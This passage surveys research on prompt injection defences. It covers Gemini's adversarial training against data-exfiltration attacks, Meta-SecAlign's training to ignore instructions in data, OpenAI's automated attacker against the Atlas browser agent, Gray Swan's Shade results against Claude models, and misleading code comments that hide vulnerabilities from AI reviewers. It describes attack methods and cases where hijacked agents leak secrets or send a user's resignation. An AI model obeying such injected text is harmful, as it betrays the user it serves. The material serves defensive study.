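Most of the laboratories' tests measure a different harm, such as an agent sending private data to an attacker, rather than an insecure line in a program. Their attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wants. The tests are still relevant because the laboratories train much larger models than those trained in most of the earlier experiments.

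### Stored and fresh attacks on Gemini

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the Flash versions of Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 as assistants with access to email and a calendar. Each test conversation contained a secret, such as a passport number. The user then asked for a summary of an email or calendar entry in which an attacker had hidden text. The attack succeeded if Gemini called a function that sent the secret to the attacker.

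Three automated methods searched for attack text that worked across many conversations. TAP and Actor-Critic generated text in ordinary language. Beam Search appended random tokens to a plain request and kept those that made Gemini more likely to comply, much as INSEC does.

To train Gemini 2.5, the researchers generated thousands of attacks modeled on successful ones from all three searches. To obtain the correct responses, they gave Gemini an added warning and kept only answers that did what the user asked and ignored the attacker. They trained it on attacks on the email function but left out those on the calendar function.

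They then reran the searches from scratch against Gemini 2.5. The table gives the success rate of each search's best text on conversations not used in that search.

| Search | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

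The average fell from 89.4% to 42.1%. Gemini 2.5 resisted random tokens almost completely, even with the calendar function, but TAP's fluent text still worked with that function 94.6% of the time. TAP needed 2,160 queries to find that text, half as many as against Gemini 2.0. If code models respond to training in the same way, a defence could stop opaque strings but not fluent comments.

Beam Search may have failed partly because of a weakness in the search. When Shi and colleagues tested eight other defences, attacks tuned on the undefended model beat attacks tuned on the defended one in a third of cases. They suspect that some defences give a search poor feedback without making the model much safer.

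Stored attacks gave a far more favourable result. The researchers collected 1,799 prompts containing attacks tuned on Gemini 2.0, using five tools absent from the adversarial training. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% against Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had tested it only with stored attacks.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 differs from 2.0 in many other ways and the researchers report no results for a version of 2.5 without adversarial training. They suspect that the newer model's greater ability made it more vulnerable to attacks written in ordinary language. If so, adversarial training helped more against TAP than it appears to in the table.

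The evidence on usefulness has the same gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392 on LMArena, which ranks models by people's votes, matching other leading models at the time. Adversarial training did not ruin the model, but detecting a small loss would require comparing it with a copy trained without adversarial training.

The results show some transfer to an unfamiliar tool. Transfer to an unfamiliar search was not tested, because the same three searches supplied both the training examples and the test. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that any protection against unknown attacks is impossible to quantify.

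Warning the model, after the retrieved text, not to reveal private information reduced the success rate much more than training did. With the warning, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 in the calendar test and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. However, the warning named the exact harm that the test measured, and it could stop users from intentionally sharing their own data. Jenko and colleagues' more general reminder to write secure code had much less effect on INSEC.

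### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner test because it compares the same open models before and after training. Its method puts untrusted data in a separate, labelled part of the input and trains the model not to follow instructions there.

For each training example, they take a request with some data, such as a request for a recipe and the word "omelette". They then insert an unrelated request into the data, such as a question about the origins of yoga. The preferred response is the model's own answer to the clean input, and the rejected response is its answer to the inserted request. Training minimises

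$$L = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y^{+})-r(y^{-})\,]\big), \qquad r(y)=\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the attacked input, $y^{+}$ is the preferred response and $y^{-}$ is the rejected one. A response's probability is $p_\theta$ under the model in training and $p_0$ under the original model, so $r(y)$ is positive if training has made $y$ more likely. The function $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from the original model. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the yoga answer to the recipe.

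An earlier version, SecAlign, always put the inserted request at the end of the data. Chen and colleagues found that this taught models to ignore whatever instruction came last, even the user's. With inserted requests only at the end, Llama-3.3-70B completed 15.5% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents. When the researchers put about half of the requests at the start, it completed 84.5%. Attacks on AgentDojo rarely succeeded in either case (0% and 1.9%), so testing security alone would not have revealed the problem. Li and colleagues found a similar shortcut in the chat models discussed earlier.

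The full method protected well against fixed attacks that were absent from training. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general requests, it cut their success rate against Llama-3.3-70B from 95.7% to 0.5%. The researchers then ran GCG, a search that uses the model's gradients to find a suffix of tokens. Training reduced GCG's success rate from 98.1% to 47.1% on the same model and from 87.0% to 20.7% on Llama-3.1-8B.

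This is good evidence of partial transfer. The training examples contained plain requests and imitation conversation turns, with no strings from an automated search, yet the training also gave some protection against new GCG strings. Nearly half of those attacks still succeeded against the larger model.

Training lowered scores only slightly on the eight benchmarks of usefulness, none of which measures programming. The largest loss for any of the five models was 3.1 percentage points, and Llama-3.3-70B lost at most 2.7. On AgentDojo, the 70B model improved from 59.8% to 84.5% because training removed two faults in how it called tools. The three other models tested on AgentDojo each lost between 1 and 2.1 points.

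The method relies on software to label untrusted text, which is hard in code because, as Munir and colleagues noted, one file may mix the developer's comments with a stranger's. If a tool labelled the whole file as untrusted, the model would also disregard useful instructions in it, such as "return amounts in cents".

Chen and colleagues tested whether the trained model could still process text that looks like an instruction. When they asked Llama-3.3-70B to rephrase commands without carrying them out, it succeeded 19.8% of the time before training and 78.9% after. The model had learned to treat a command as text, which is useful for summarising or translating a file. But to write code that follows a legitimate comment, the model has to act on the comment.

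### Training against an attacker that learns

OpenAI repeatedly attacks and retrains the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacking model trained with reinforcement learning and rewarded for successful attacks. The attacker proposes a text, and a simulator returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can then revise the text several times before submitting it.

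In one case, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on such attacks, prioritizing those that still succeed. Some of the attacker's strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's tests with human attackers, so this training can cover more than a fixed list of known attacks.

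The account gives no attack success rates, number of attempts or measure of usefulness. OpenAI also released the retrained model with stronger safeguards around it, so if fewer attacks on Atlas succeeded, it would be unclear whether the retraining or the safeguards had helped. OpenAI considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully solved.

### Coding agents under repeated attack

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) describes a test in which the security firm Gray Swan trained an automated attacker, Shade, against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan then ran Shade unchanged against newer models on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each.

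The table shows results with and without Anthropic's probes, filters that check tool output for injected instructions before the model acts on it. All four models used extended reasoning. A scenario counts as broken if at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded.

| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Successful attempts, probes | Scenarios broken, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
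| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

The number of attempts matters a great deal. With probes, only about one attempt in 250 succeeded against Opus 5, but Shade still broke more than a quarter of the scenarios. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in $k$ attempts with probability

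$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time. At least one attack succeeded 33.6% of the time in ten attempts and 63% of the time in 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, those figures would be 38% and 99%. Some scenarios probably resist almost every attack while others fail after a few attempts, so an average success rate is a poor guide to the weakest scenarios.

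Gray Swan tested each model with and without the probes. For Fable 5.1, the probes stopped more than three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. The effect of training can't be isolated, because Anthropic describes its training data only in general terms and gives no results for copies trained without examples of prompt injection. For the same reason, the card's scores on programming benchmarks can't show whether training on such examples made the models worse at programming.

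Even without probes, the figures for Fable 5.1 partly reflect Claude Opus 4.8, which can answer instead when a safety classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1. This happened in about half of the coding runs in a separate Gray Swan benchmark.

It is also unclear how new Shade's attacks were to these models. Shade had not trained against them, but Anthropic could have used Shade's earlier attacks as training data. An attacker trained directly on Fable 5.1 might do better than Shade did, but Anthropic points out that real attackers seldom know the exact task in advance or get 200 attempts without detection.

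Sonnet 5 resisted Shade far better than Fable 5.1, which was Anthropic's most capable model at the time. Shi and colleagues likewise found that successive versions of Gemini became much more capable without a similar gain in robustness. Sonnet 5 may have had better training against injection, or Shade may have learned attacks that work better on the larger models.

The separate benchmark consists of 1,804 stored attacks from public competitions, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on several models. In its coding scenarios, attacks on Fable 5.1 had a success rate of 0.3% after 15 attempts. The scenarios and number of attempts differ from Shade's, so the difference in success rates does not measure how much an attacker gains by adapting. The results do show that a model can look safe on stored attacks even when a persistent attacker can break most of another set of scenarios.

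Across coding, tool use and control of a computer screen, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 1.0% for Fable 5.1. The lowest rate for another company's model was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Because these are finished products, the differences could come from training, added safeguards or general ability.

Changes in the tests make it hard to follow progress over time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Opus 5 an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The September system card gives 4.8% on a version with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. For Fable 5 in coding environments, the rate rose from 0.41% in the June system card, as quoted by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), to 9.70% in September. The conditions may have differed, and Gray Swan had corrected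 an error in its reasoning settings, but a stronger attacker could also explain much of the rise.

Robustness in one setting is also a poor predictor of robustness in another. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment. When the same model controlled a computer through its graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

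### Fixed comments and code reviewers

Thornton tested whether comments could hide vulnerabilities from eight models acting as code reviewers. Each of the 100 short test programs, written in Python, JavaScript or Java, contained one vulnerability. Of the 14,012 evaluations, 9,366 measured the effect of comments and 4,646 tested defences.

Thornton prepared eight versions of the code that differed in their comments. One had no comments, two had accurate or neutral comments, and five had comments meant to mislead the reviewer, though three of those five covered only 30 programs. The table compares the version without comments with the main adversarial version, whose comments claimed that earlier reviews or outside controls had made the code safe. "Newly missed" counts vulnerabilities that the model found only without the adversarial comments, and "newly found" counts those it found only with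 them.

| Model | Found without comments | Found with adversarial comments | Newly missed | Newly found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
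| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The more elaborate comments did no better, and the five commercial models still found over 95% of the vulnerabilities in the 30 programs. But those programs were easier than the rest and included no Java.

The overall changes were small because losses and gains largely cancelled out. With comments added, the three open models missed between 14% and 23% of the vulnerabilities they had found without them, but found a similar number that they had missed before. Thornton ran each case only once, so some of these changes may be due to chance. Running the uncommented programs twice would have shown how often a model changes its answer when the input stays the same.

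The test could also miss a modest effect, such as a real loss of five detections per 100 vulnerabilities. If comments made no difference, a changed verdict would be equally likely to go either way, so five changes that all favoured the attacker would give a p-value of $2\times(1/2)^5 = 0.0625$, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

The scoring may also have inflated the models' results. An answer counted as correct if it contained a keyword for the vulnerability, so a model could be marked correct for repeating "SQL injection" from a comment that dismissed the risk. Thornton checked 14 answers to the more elaborate comments and found one such case. The study also included no safe programs, so it can't show whether a model found more flaws by raising more false alarms.

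Most importantly, Thornton wrote the comments in advance and did not adapt them to any model. In July 2026, *ALIBI* reported that comments adapted to the reviewer succeeded more than 90% of the time against each of four detectors. These detectors used smaller or older models than the best in Thornton's study.

Thornton's defences change the reviewer's input or procedure and involve no retraining. The average results for four commercial models were:

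| Defence | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|
| None | 92.5% |
| Remove all comments | 93.2% |
| Warn the model about suspicious comments | 95.1% |
| Review the code with and without comments | 96.1% |
| Add findings from static analysis | 96.9% |

The defences probably helped less than these figures suggest. Each model had about 290 evaluations with each defence, compared with at most 100 for the first row, so the defence results must cover additional comment versions. If these include the versions limited to the 30 easier programs, the scores would rise even if the defence did nothing. The warning about suspicious comments recovered none of the vulnerabilities that the models had missed without a defence, which fits this explanation.

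Static analysis recovered 47% of the missed vulnerabilities, the most of any defence. But Thornton had confirmed beforehand that static analysis tools could detect every vulnerability in the set. In a real project, the tools would miss some flaws and raise some false alarms, so their findings would be less reliable.

Thornton advises against removing comments because DeepSeek Chat found 93% of vulnerabilities with the adversarial comments and 89% without them. The difference is about four programs, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 did better without the comments. Thornton got more promising results by simply telling the commercial models to treat all comments as untrusted and judge only the code, which reduced the number of newly missed vulnerabilities from 14 to 4.
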